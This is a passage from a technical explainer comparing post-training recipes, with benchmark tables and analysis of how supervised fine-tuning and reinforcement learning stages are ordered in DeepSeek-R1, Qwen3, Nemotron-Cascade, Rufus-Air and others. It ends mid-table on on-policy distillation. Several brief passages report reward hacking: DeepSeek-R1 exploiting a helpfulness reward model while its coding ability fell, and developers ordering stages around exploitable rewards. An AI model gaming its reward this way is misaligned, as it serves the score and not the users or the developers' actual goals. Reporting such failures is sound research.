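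DeepSeek says its motive for this stage was mainly "product-driven". Users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds human and uses the first person, and R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. The company warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much.

Since R1-Zero wrote the cold-start solutions, R1 draws on reinforcement learning from the outset, although it shares no reinforced weights with R1-Zero.

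The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 80,000 reasoning problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. DeepSeek kept most of R1-Zero's settings and added a reward for language consistency, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent, whereas the model otherwise mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower, which DeepSeek accepted to make the reasoning readable.

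The third stage is SFT on 804,745 examples. To produce about 600,000 of them, DeepSeek sampled solutions from the second-stage checkpoint and kept only the correct ones. Reinforcement learning had used only problems whose answers a program could check, but here DeepSeek added problems whose answers DeepSeek-V3 judged against a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

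The remaining 200,000 or so examples cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and many of them come from DeepSeek-V3's own SFT data. DeepSeek also added software engineering tasks at this point. The general-domain examples make up 22% of the dataset but are so short that they account for only about 6% of its tokens.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks together. Programs again score the reasoning, and reward models score helpfulness and safety. The stage lasts 1,700 steps, and the general prompts and preference rewards appear only in the final 400. DeepSeek had found that R1 exploited the helpfulness reward model when trained against it for longer. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

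### Why the second SFT stage could start from the base model

DeepSeek trained the third stage of R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base and discarded the weights from the preceding reinforcement learning stage. The order of the stages can wrongly suggest that one model was trained four times. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to include R1, says that the third stage continues from the second-stage checkpoint. But DeepSeek's own appendix states that both SFT stages train the base model, for two to three epochs.

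The appendix passage that reports the restart gives no reason for it, but several are plausible. DeepSeek describes the reinforced model's output as sometimes chaotic. Filtering removes the bad examples from the dataset, but continuing from the same checkpoint would have kept the weights that produced them. The dataset is also large, at about 4.3 billion tokens per epoch, so the old weights might have contributed little. DeepSeek also needed a dataset that worked without the reinforced checkpoint, because it used the same examples to train six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama.

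The intermediate checkpoints, which DeepSeek calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, show how well the restart worked. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, Aider-Polyglot tests practical coding, and C-Eval and SimpleQA test knowledge. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model as the judge.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1: cold start | Dev2: reasoning RL | Dev3: second SFT | R1: last RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
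| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| C-Eval | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
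| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The cold-start model follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but is much worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the weaker mathematics to the small cold-start dataset. Even so, a few thousand examples raised the share of AIME problems solved from 15.6%, the base model's score at the start of R1-Zero's training, to 59.0%, about 70% of the way to R1-Zero's score.

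Reinforcement learning on reasoning then raised the AIME score by 15 points and the Codeforces rating by 153. It left IFEval almost unchanged and lowered ArenaHard by 3.8 points, as one would expect from rewards that don't measure instruction following or style.

Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on AIME even though its training had restarted from the base model, so its training data had preserved the mathematical gains from reinforcement learning. IFEval and AlpacaEval each rose by about 6 points and Aider-Polyglot by 19, which DeepSeek attributes to the general and software engineering examples. Some knowledge scores fell, with C-Eval down by 5.5 points and SimpleQA by 3.3.

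Dev1 and Dev3 make a cleaner comparison than any two neighbouring columns because both are the same base model after one SFT stage with the same training settings, and only the data differ. Dev3, trained on the larger dataset, most of it sampled after reinforcement learning, scored 19 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on AlpacaEval. The comparison can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of examples written by a better model.

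Most of the improvement in preference scores came from the last stage, which raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. The gain on AIME was marginal, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283, more than in either of the two previous stages, although DeepSeek describes the gains in both mathematics and code as marginal.

The finished R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. These two results seem to support DeepSeek's argument that SFT may hinder a model from discovering good ways to reason, but R1-Zero's additional training could explain them just as well. R1-Zero used 101,000 GPU hours and R1 used 41,000. For the last fifth of its run, R1-Zero could also write answers twice as long as R1's first reinforcement stage allowed.

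DeepSeek ablated the language reward but none of the four stages. Training Dev2 itself on the 800,000 examples would have tested the restart, and giving Dev2 more reinforcement learning on the same problems would have tested whether it needed a second SFT stage.

### Qwen3 adds a second way of answering

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recipe that alternates in the same way but for a different purpose. Qwen3 can either write a long chain of thought before it answers or answer directly. Its developers wanted both modes in one model so that users could choose between them and nobody had to run two models. The largest models went through all four stages, while the smaller ones were distilled from them.

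Qwen3's cold start, its first SFT stage, uses problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that have verified answers or tests. An older Qwen chat model filtered out questions that were hard to verify and those it could answer correctly without a chain of thought. The solutions came from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model. QwQ-32B had already gone through reinforcement learning, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, so the cold start also passes on the results of that training.

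Qwen's developers used as few examples and training steps as they could in this stage. They wanted the model to learn basic patterns of reasoning and leave the rest for reinforcement learning to improve. Experiments by Kang and colleagues support keeping the stage short.

Reasoning RL uses GRPO on 3,995 problems, about a twentieth of the number in R1's corresponding stage. Qwen chose problems that the cold start had not used and that were as hard as possible while still learnable for the cold-start model. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, improved its AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps. Qwen kept the model's entropy steady or slowly rising and did not have to adjust any settings during the run.

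The third stage, called thinking mode fusion, applies SFT to the reinforced checkpoint. Some of the data consists of answers with written-out reasoning, which the reinforced model generated for the cold-start questions. Qwen included them so that the extra SFT would not damage the model's reasoning. The rest consists of direct answers to a wide range of requests, including coding, translation, creative writing and role-play. A flag in the prompt sets the mode, and direct answers contain an empty reasoning section so that both kinds share one format.

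The fused model can answer from unfinished reasoning, although Qwen did not train it to do so. This lets users set a limit on thinking. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops the chain of thought and tells the model to answer.

General RL, the last stage, covers more than 20 tasks, including following instructions, using tools, and switching correctly between modes. Some rewards come from rules, some from a language model that compares the answer with a reference, and some from a reward model trained on human preferences. The report does not give the size of either SFT stage.

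Qwen tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. Its own tests included ThinkFollow, which measures whether the model switches modes when told to, and CounterFactQA, which measures whether it notices that a question rests on a false premise.

| Benchmark | Reasoning RL, thinking | Fusion, thinking | General RL, thinking | Fusion, direct | General RL, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
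| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| Tool use (Qwen's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |

The fusion stage established the second mode. The model scored 88.7 on ThinkFollow after this stage and 98.9 after general RL. Fusion also improved the thinking mode on several general tests. These improvements probably carried over from the direct answers, because the thinking examples were the model's own answers to old reasoning problems and are unlikely to have taught it much about instructions or false premises.

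The thinking mode got worse at hard reasoning over the two stages, losing 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and it accepted the loss in exchange for versatility.

The 1.9-point drop in AIME score during fusion is probably more than sampling noise, but the further 0.5-point drop during general RL could easily be chance. Each score averages 64 answers to each of 30 problems, so its standard error from sampling is at most about 0.9 points.

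### Two uses for the same stage

R1 and Qwen3 both run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning, twice, and *What Broke & Why* treats them as the same recipe under different names. However, the second SFT stage serves a different purpose in each recipe because it starts from a different checkpoint.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Second SFT starts from | Base model | Reinforced checkpoint |
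| Purpose of the reinforced model's answers | Carry its reasoning over to new weights | Protect reasoning that the weights already hold |
| Purpose of the other examples | Add writing, knowledge and software engineering | Add direct answers |
| AIME 2024 before and after | 74.0, 78.1 | 83.8, 81.9 |

DeepSeek used this stage mainly to transfer what the model had learned through reinforcement learning. Without the 600,000 sampled solutions, almost nothing from the second stage would have reached the final model. A dataset can transfer a skill only if it is large and varied enough to represent that skill, which may be why DeepSeek collected so many solutions and added new kinds of problems.

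Qwen used the stage mainly to add behaviour that reasoning RL had not trained. A model that almost always thinks before answering gives RL hardly any direct answers to reward, whereas SFT can teach them from examples. However, the model may then also answer directly when it should think. If the reinforced model starts an answer directly only 1% of the time, each direct example has a loss of 4.6 at the start of the answer, and training can reduce that loss by making direct answers more likely for every prompt, including hard mathematics. Training on the model's own thinking answers as well counteracts this, and the flags allow the model to fit both kinds of example.

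The evidence for collecting is stronger than the evidence for adding behaviour at this point in the sequence. R1's third stage started from the base model and reached a high AIME score, so the model must have learned the skill from that stage's data. Qwen3's scores show that the fusion stage worked, but Qwen might have achieved the same result by including direct answers in the cold start and training both modes with reinforcement learning. Like DeepSeek, Qwen measured the stages in sequence, and its report includes neither a run of that alternative nor one that skips fusion and goes straight to general RL.

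### What Qwen did next

Qwen soon separated the two modes again. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a later version of one of the smaller models, has no switch between modes. It also reports that the default prompt template of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking makes the model think every time.

The recipe for Qwen's vision models changed in the same direction. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (November 2025) describes separate SFT data for thinking and non-thinking models. Training starts with SFT, first on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and then on long documents and videos of up to 256,000 tokens. The models then learn from a stronger teacher using only text, which also improves their reasoning about images. The final stage is reinforcement learning, first for reasoning and then for general tasks.

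This outline has no SFT stage after reinforcement learning. Once each model had only one mode, Qwen no longer needed a fusion stage. The losses on hard problems may have been part of the reason for the split, but general RL, which Qwen kept, accounted for some of those losses.

### MAI-Thinking-1 collects from several runs

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, uses SFT to combine the results of several reinforcement learning runs in one model. It has a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active for each token. *microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the specialists in Lambert and Timbers's outline as separate copies of the base model. These copies became teachers for a single student, which then went through reinforcement learning itself. The article reports that the post-training data included more than 5 million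 science and mathematics questions and 160,000 coding questions. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1*, the model's catalogue page, confirms that models generated the SFT answers.

DeepSeek had a choice about its second SFT stage because it could have kept training its one reinforced checkpoint. A developer with several specialist models has no single checkpoint with all their skills. One way to combine those skills is to fine-tune one model on a dataset of the specialists' answers. The final reinforcement learning stage can then train that model on all the skills.

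Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1's reinforcement learning includes helpfulness and safety, and describes balancing refusal and compliance as a key technical challenge. The finished model scores 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. Readers can't tell from these scores how much the SFT stage contributed.

### Limite 1B returns to SFT when reinforcement learning fails

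The company Paradigma went back to SFT for a more practical reason when it trained Limite 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model for mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning had stopped working. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's post-training as alternating SFT with reinforcement learning. The full sequence was distillation from a larger model, DPO, two reinforcement learning runs, two short SFT stages and a third reinforcement learning run.

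Sampling long solutions is slow, so the team tried to learn as much as possible from each batch. It used learning rates 10 to 20 times higher than usual, and in the first run it updated the model an average of 19 times per batch. After 213 updates, the model had drifted too far from the version that generated the answers, and the reward eventually collapsed. The team went back to the checkpoint from update 213 and halved the number of updates per batch, but the second run improved the model only slightly before collapsing too.

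Lowering the learning rate might have prevented this, but the team thought it would waste expensive samples. The team also believed that reinforcement learning in this setting only strengthens what a model can already do, and the model was still weak in particular areas of mathematics. The SFT stages therefore used problems from those areas, with solutions by two much newer and stronger Qwen3.8 models. The team added some proofs, and solutions by Limite to limit how far the model moved from the checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

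Unlike DeepSeek and Qwen, Limite's developers also describe protecting the earlier training by averaging the weights from before and after each SFT stage. In their experience, SFT gives the model new abilities but makes its answers less coherent, and averaging balances the new abilities against coherence.

The developers raised the limit on answer length when they returned to SFT, so it is hard to tell from the scores how much the return itself helped. The table gives the average over their seven mathematics benchmarks at each limit. For the shorter limit, they estimated the score after SFT by cutting off answers that exceeded it.

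| After | Up to 61,440 tokens | Up to 126,976 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 56.3 | 57.9 |
| DPO | 56.0 | 65.7 |
| First reinforcement learning run | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| Second reinforcement learning run | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| SFT and weight averaging | about 66.6 | 70.0 |
| Third reinforcement learning run | not reported | 72.8 |

The first reinforcement learning run seems to add 8.4 points with the shorter limit, but the gain disappears with the longer one. The run had mainly taught the model to finish within the limit, and its average answer on AIME 2026 shrank from about 32,800 tokens to 19,500. SFT added 6.1 points with the longer limit but only about 2.4 with the shorter one, so much of its benefit depended on room for longer reasoning.

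Some of the remaining benefit must come from the stronger models that wrote the solutions. The third reinforcement learning run then added 2.7 points in 59 updates, but it also had a longer answer limit and a new value model, the second network that PPO uses. Prignano and colleagues attribute the gain to both the value model and the better starting checkpoint.

Limite's developers ran no comparison in which reinforcement learning continued at a lower learning rate. That comparison matters for other developers because the instability came from an unusually aggressive setup. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps at only 15% to 30% of Limite's learning rate.

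## Ordering the rewards within reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems first and on general tasks later, with SFT in between. Several later recipes run their reinforcement learning stages consecutively and add agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools such as a search engine or a command line. A developer with rewards for mathematics, code, agent tasks and human preference can train on them in turn or mix them in a single stage.

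### What separate stages make easier

Some rewards take much longer to compute than others. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution almost instantly, but testing code requires running it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a batch of 1,024 programs took an average of 1,172 seconds, or 416 seconds when the checks overlapped with other work. In a batch that mixes mathematics and code, the model can't learn from any of the answers until the code checks finish.

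The best settings also differ by task. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon recipe with eight stages, allowed 30,000 tokens per answer for reasoning problems and about 16,000 for instruction-following. The coding stage started with a limit of about 64,000, but 11% to 28% of answers in each batch hit it, so the team doubled it. After that, almost every answer finished, and the LiveCodeBench score kept rising. A joint run can also give each task its own limit, but then every batch has to wait for the longest answers.

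Mixing raises the further question of how much each reward should count. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation puts all rewards on one scale. If $k$ of $G$ answers succeed, and all successes get one reward and all failures another, each success has the weight

$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-k)(G-1)}{kG}}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a single success in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.75, whether its reward beat the others by 1.0 or by 0.1. The language model that judged Rufus-Air's search answers gave partial credit and sometimes scored the same answer differently, so a gap of 0.1 could be noise. Chang and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In a test that changed nothing else, scores on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it. But without the division, a reward that runs from 0 to 10 affects training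 ten times as strongly as one that runs from 0 to 1, so a developer who mixes rewards has to set their scales by hand.

### When a later stage erodes an earlier one

Training on one reward at a time avoids this weighing, but every stage changes the same model's weights, and its reward usually doesn't measure the skills trained earlier. Wang and colleagues expect the model to forget less during reinforcement learning than during SFT, because it learns from its own answers, and habits that still earn a reward keep appearing in them. Rewards for different tasks also tend to reinforce the same habits. For example, rambling less helps with both code and chat.

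They expect trouble when two rewards conflict on similar prompts. If a user asks for a summary within 300 words, a program that counts words gives full marks to any summary within the limit, even a badly written one. A reward model trained on human preferences may favour a better summary that exceeds the limit.

### Reasoning first, preference last

DeepSeek-V2 (2024) used two reinforcement learning stages, first for reasoning and then for human preference. *GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University, describes three stages, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use.

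GLM-5's reasoning stage mixes mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools in roughly equal shares, and the team saw steady gains in all four. GLM-5 thus groups similar tasks together and trains on dissimilar ones separately.

The paper calls its overall sequence "a progressive alignment strategy", which describes the order more than it explains it. One likely reason for training agent tasks in a separate stage is engineering. The reasoning stage trains only on answers from the current model. Agent tasks take so long that the same approach would leave many processors idle. In the agent stage, the team therefore lets the model keep generating while training continues, and corrects for answers from slightly older versions.

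GLM-5's general stage covers accuracy, tone and the quality of particular kinds of writing. It combines three sources of reward because each has a different weakness. Rules cover only what a program can check, reward models are easier to exploit, and language models that write out an evaluation give noisier scores. The team also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, after finding that training on model-written answers alone tends to make a model wordy and formulaic. Because training on each new objective can weaken earlier skills, GLM-5 ends with a distillation stage to restore them.

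### Nemotron-Cascade puts preference first

Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade models nearly reverse this order. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained the models on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order.

They give two reasons for starting with preference rewards. First, these rewards make answers shorter and less repetitive, which helps the model finish its reasoning within the token limit. Second, moving from general skills to specialized ones is meant to keep general training from overwriting the specialized skills.

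The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written-out reasoning. The model answers IFEval without reasoning and the other benchmarks with reasoning. SWE-bench Verified measures how often a model fixes real software issues.

| Benchmark | SFT | Preference | Instructions | Mathematics | Code | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
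| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

Preference training raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points, although its prompts included no competitive programming. The coding stage added 4.1 points. Part of the gain from preference training probably comes from answers that used to run out of tokens and now finish.

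The clearest conflict is between preference and instruction-following. Preference training lowered the model's IFEval score by 20.7 points. The next stage raised it by more than that and lowered ArenaHard by only 2.1 points. Later losses were small. AIME 2025 fell by 1.8 points over the last two stages, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues tried other orders but describe the results only in words. Swapping preference and instruction-following gave much worse results. Going from preference to mathematics without the instruction-following stage in between made very little difference. An early version trained on mathematics and code before preference, but they changed this after finding that a model with preference training started out better at mathematics and needed fewer steps in that stage. This is a good reason to expect shorter training, but it doesn't show which order produces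 the better final model.

### Why Nemotron-Cascade 2 changed the order

A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) put instruction-following before preference training, an order that had failed in the first version. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. They write that the best order depends on how a particular model behaves.

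In their experiments, instruction training could harm chat quality, but preference training had a negligible effect on instruction-following. They could therefore improve instruction-following as much as possible first, then repair chat quality with preference training. The model scored 83.1 on IFBench after instruction training and 82.9 at the end of the sequence.

Preference training had become much gentler since the first version:

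| | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preference reward | A 72-billion-parameter model that outputs one number | A 235-billion-parameter model that reasons about pairs of answers before scoring them |
| Length of the stage | About 800 steps | About 30 steps |
| Drift penalty (β) | None | 0.03 |

Wang and colleagues had predicted that a stronger reward model would reduce the conflict. The other two changes may have helped as much, but Yang and colleagues don't separate the effects. They also limited preference training to responses with written-out reasoning, because including direct answers badly damaged instruction-following.

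Both orders fit the rule of running the more damaging stage first so that the other can repair the harm. The more damaging stage was preference training in the first version and instruction training in the second. The right order therefore depends on the reward model and the training settings as well as the skills, so a developer has to measure the damage on its own model.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 also mixes some tasks in its second stage, which combines science questions (55%), tool use (30%) and answers in a required structure (15%). Yang and colleagues saw no drop in performance from this mixture, and the tasks have similar answer lengths and checking times. But adding other tasks to the long-document stage lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, so the team used only long documents in that stage.

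The model still lost some ability despite the careful ordering. After the mixed stage, the team added a distillation stage that used its best earlier checkpoint in each area as a teacher. The mathematics teacher was the SFT model, so two stages of reinforcement learning had apparently not improved the model's mathematics and had probably made it worse. In a trial with only mathematics problems, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, back to the teacher's level, while GRPO from the same starting point reached 91.0.

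### DeepSeek-V3.2 trains on everything at once

DeepSeek took a different approach in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), first using reinforcement learning to train specialist models from one base model in six areas: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then generated SFT data for the final model. After SFT, the final model was only slightly weaker than the specialists, and a single GRPO stage on reasoning, agent tasks and human preference closed the gap.

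DeepSeek says it uses a single stage to balance the different areas and avoid the forgetting that is common when stages run in turn. Lambert notes that the company had already combined verifiable and preference rewards in DeepSeek-R1's last stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't report scores for the same rewards trained in turn, so readers can't tell how much forgetting the single stage prevented.

In the joint stage, programs score reasoning and agent tasks, with adjustments for length and language mixing. A language model scores general answers against criteria specific to each prompt. DeepSeek subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so each reward's scale affects how much it counts.

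A joint stage can use different settings for different tasks. DeepSeek found that the best strength for the drift penalty varied by area, and that results in mathematics could improve with a weak penalty or none.

DeepSeek's recipe also trains each specialist in its own reinforcement learning run, and the runs can go on in parallel because none starts from another's checkpoint. SFT brings the model close to specialist level in every area before the rewards are mixed. A developer who mixed the same rewards straight after ordinary SFT might find them harder to balance.

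Joint training can also span different kinds of input, as in the text-and-image stage that Lambert and Timbers list for Kimi K2.5.

### Rufus-Air stage by stage

Chang and colleagues describe sequential training in unusual detail. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. They trained it in eight stages, each starting from the previous checkpoint.

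Chang and colleagues ordered the stages from basic to advanced skills, and from rewards that are hard to exploit to those that are easy to exploit. Under the second principle, instruction-following might belong later than they placed it, because its reward relies partly on a language model's judgement. They argue that the model was already close to the desired behaviour, which left little room for exploiting the judge, and they saw no serious cases of exploitation.

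In the table, Multi-challenge tests instructions that span a conversation. MCP-Atlas and Tau2-Retail test tool use, Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, and BrowseComp and Seal-0 test web search.

| Stage | Source of reward | Scores on its targets | Scores elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | IFBench 57.8, AIME 2025 90.8 | GPQA 68.2 |
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | GPQA 68.2 to 73.5 | AIME 2025 90.8 to 88.0; AIME 2026 90.0 to 87.4 |
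| Coding | Tests run on the code | LiveCodeBench 68.6 to 75.9 | GPQA 73.5 to 67.9; AIME 2025 88.0 to 87.6 |
| Instruction-following | Programs and a language-model judge | IFBench 63.8 to 77.8; Multi-challenge 31.1 to 55.8 | GPQA 67.9 to 71.1; AIME 2025 87.6 to 86.4 |
| General agent | Check of the final state | MCP-Atlas 35.0 to 42.8; Tau2-Retail 74.0 to 83.8 | GPQA 73.4 to 76.4; LiveCodeBench 71.2 to 73.4 |
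| Coding agent | Tests run on the result | Terminal-Bench 38.8 to 40.2; SWE-bench Verified 65.6 to 67.8 | IFEval 96.2 to 95.7; LiveCodeBench 73.4 to 75.6 |
| Search agent | Language-model judge | BrowseComp 34.2 to 37.2; Seal-0 48.6 to 54.0 | Not reported |
| Preference | Reward model | ArenaHard v2, hard prompts 83.1 to 89.1; creative writing 38.6 to 53.0 | IFBench 80.0 to 80.7; AIME 2024 85.0 to 83.8 |

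Every reinforcement learning stage improved its targets, and most of the losses elsewhere are too small to interpret. Repeated AIME 2025 tests of the SFT checkpoint differed by as much as 4.6 points, and the checkpoint after the instruction-following stage scored 71.1 on GPQA in one evaluation and 73.4 in another. The largest apparent loss, a 5.6-point fall on GPQA after the coding stage, had disappeared by the end, when the model scored 75.6.

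Chang and colleagues didn't track the same benchmarks at every stage, so the table can't show how every skill changed over the whole sequence. SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6 to 67.8 in the coding-agent stage, but the finished model scored 65.6 again. They didn't measure it after the search stage, so either of the last two stages could have caused the drop. Multi-challenge rose from 55.8 after its own stage to 65.8 in the finished model.

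Compute limited the coding-agent stage because each reward required an isolated computer environment, tens to hundreds of tool calls and then a set of tests. Chang and colleagues stopped when they ran out of compute rather than when the scores levelled off, so the small gains provide little evidence about whether this stage came at the right point in the sequence.

They argue that putting preference last shortens the time during which training can exploit an unreliable reward. That doesn't quite follow, because a 30-step stage exposes the model to its reward for 30 steps wherever it comes. The position does affect which stages start from a model with any bad habits learned from that reward. If preference comes early, later training builds on those habits but may also correct them. If it comes last, no later stage can correct them, but the developer can pick a checkpoint from before they become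 serious.

The choice of prompts also mattered when Chang and colleagues tried several preference datasets in the same final position. Unfiltered prompts from one dataset noticeably worsened coding and instruction-following, while another set lowered scores on scientific reasoning and instruction-following. The version they kept changed scores on the benchmarks they monitored by at most 1.3 points.

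They also found that instruction training brought larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than when it started directly from SFT, especially on the most complex instructions. They attribute this to a model's need to reason about several constraints before it can satisfy them all. They give no figures, and they did not run the reasoning stage after the instruction stage. Nemotron-Cascade 2 started with instruction-following and finished with 82.9 on IFBench, against 76.9 for Rufus-Air. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but strong instruction-following evidently does not require reinforcement learning on reasoning.

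### Whether one arrangement is better

Several orders can work, but the evidence doesn't show that any of them is best. Preference training comes first in Nemotron-Cascade, in the middle in Nemotron-Cascade 2, last in Rufus-Air and alongside everything else in DeepSeek-V3.2. Both Nemotron-Cascade recipes and Rufus-Air compare orders without giving figures, and Chang and colleagues describe their order as "one that worked, not one shown to be optimal".

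Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of reward order, even when they share a base model. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores 87.2 on LiveCodeBench v6, while Nvidia's earlier Nemotron-3-Nano, trained from the same base, scores 68.3. But the newer model also had different SFT data and an additional distillation stage.

A few practical choices have better support. Developers can mix tasks when the rewards agree and the answers take similar time to generate and check, as in GLM-5's reasoning stage and the second stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2. When two rewards conflict, developers can run the more damaging stage first so that the later stage may repair the harm. They can identify the more damaging stage only by retesting earlier skills after each stage.

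## Training specialists separately and distilling them into one model

When rewards conflict, a developer can also train a separate copy of the model, called a specialist, for each area, so that training one specialist can't erode the skills of another. The developer then has to combine the specialists into one model. DeepSeek-V3.2 and MAI-Thinking-1 did this mostly through SFT on the specialists' answers. In 2026 several developers turned to on-policy distillation, in which the specialists score the new model's own answers token by token.

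### How on-policy distillation works

The model in training is the student, and a frozen model serves as the teacher. Each update has four steps:

1. The student samples an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer without writing one of its own. At every position, it gives a probability for each possible next token.
3. The training code measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
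4. An update moves the student towards the teacher, and the student samples new answers.

The usual measure is the reverse KL divergence. It is the divergence in the drift penalty of reinforcement learning, with the teacher $\pi_T$ in place of the reference model:

$$L_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

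Suppose the student has written "The exterior angles of a hexagon add up to" and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log of teacher's probability over student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 60% | 20% | −1.10 |
| 360 | 30% | 70% | +0.85 |
| exactly | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The divergence at this position is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.41. Training lowers it by shifting probability from 720 to the correct 360.

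Many implementations use only the token that the student sampled, with its log ratio as the weight in a reinforcement learning update. If the student wrote 720, the update makes 720 less likely but doesn't indicate what should replace it. Averaged over many samples, these updates move the student in the right direction, but they are very noisy. Comparing the teacher and student over the full vocabulary is less noisy, but it requires the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 or more tokens at every position.

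Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalizes tokens that are unlikely under the teacher and only lightly penalizes the student for missing good alternatives. If the teacher gives two wordings 49.5% each and the student gives them 98% and 1%, the reverse divergence is 0.63, while the forward divergence, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability, is 1.59. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which covers a model distilled from four teachers, describes a forward version that compares the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and pools the rest.

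### Imitation, reward and distillation

SFT on a teacher's answers also gives feedback on every token, but only for text that the teacher wrote. A student that makes a mistake in the third line of a proof has to continue from a line that isn't in any of the examples. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own text, including what the student writes after a mistake.

Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own text, but one reward usually covers the whole answer. If a 10,000-token solution is wrong, the reward doesn't show which token introduced the error. A teacher's probabilities also provide a training signal when every answer in a GRPO group fails.

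The drawback is that distillation aims at the teacher, not at the correct answer. Where the teacher is wrong, the student learns the error.

Alibaba's Qwen3 report compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model. The Qwen team first trained the model on answers from larger models, then applied each method separately to that checkpoint.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA | GPU hours |
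|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
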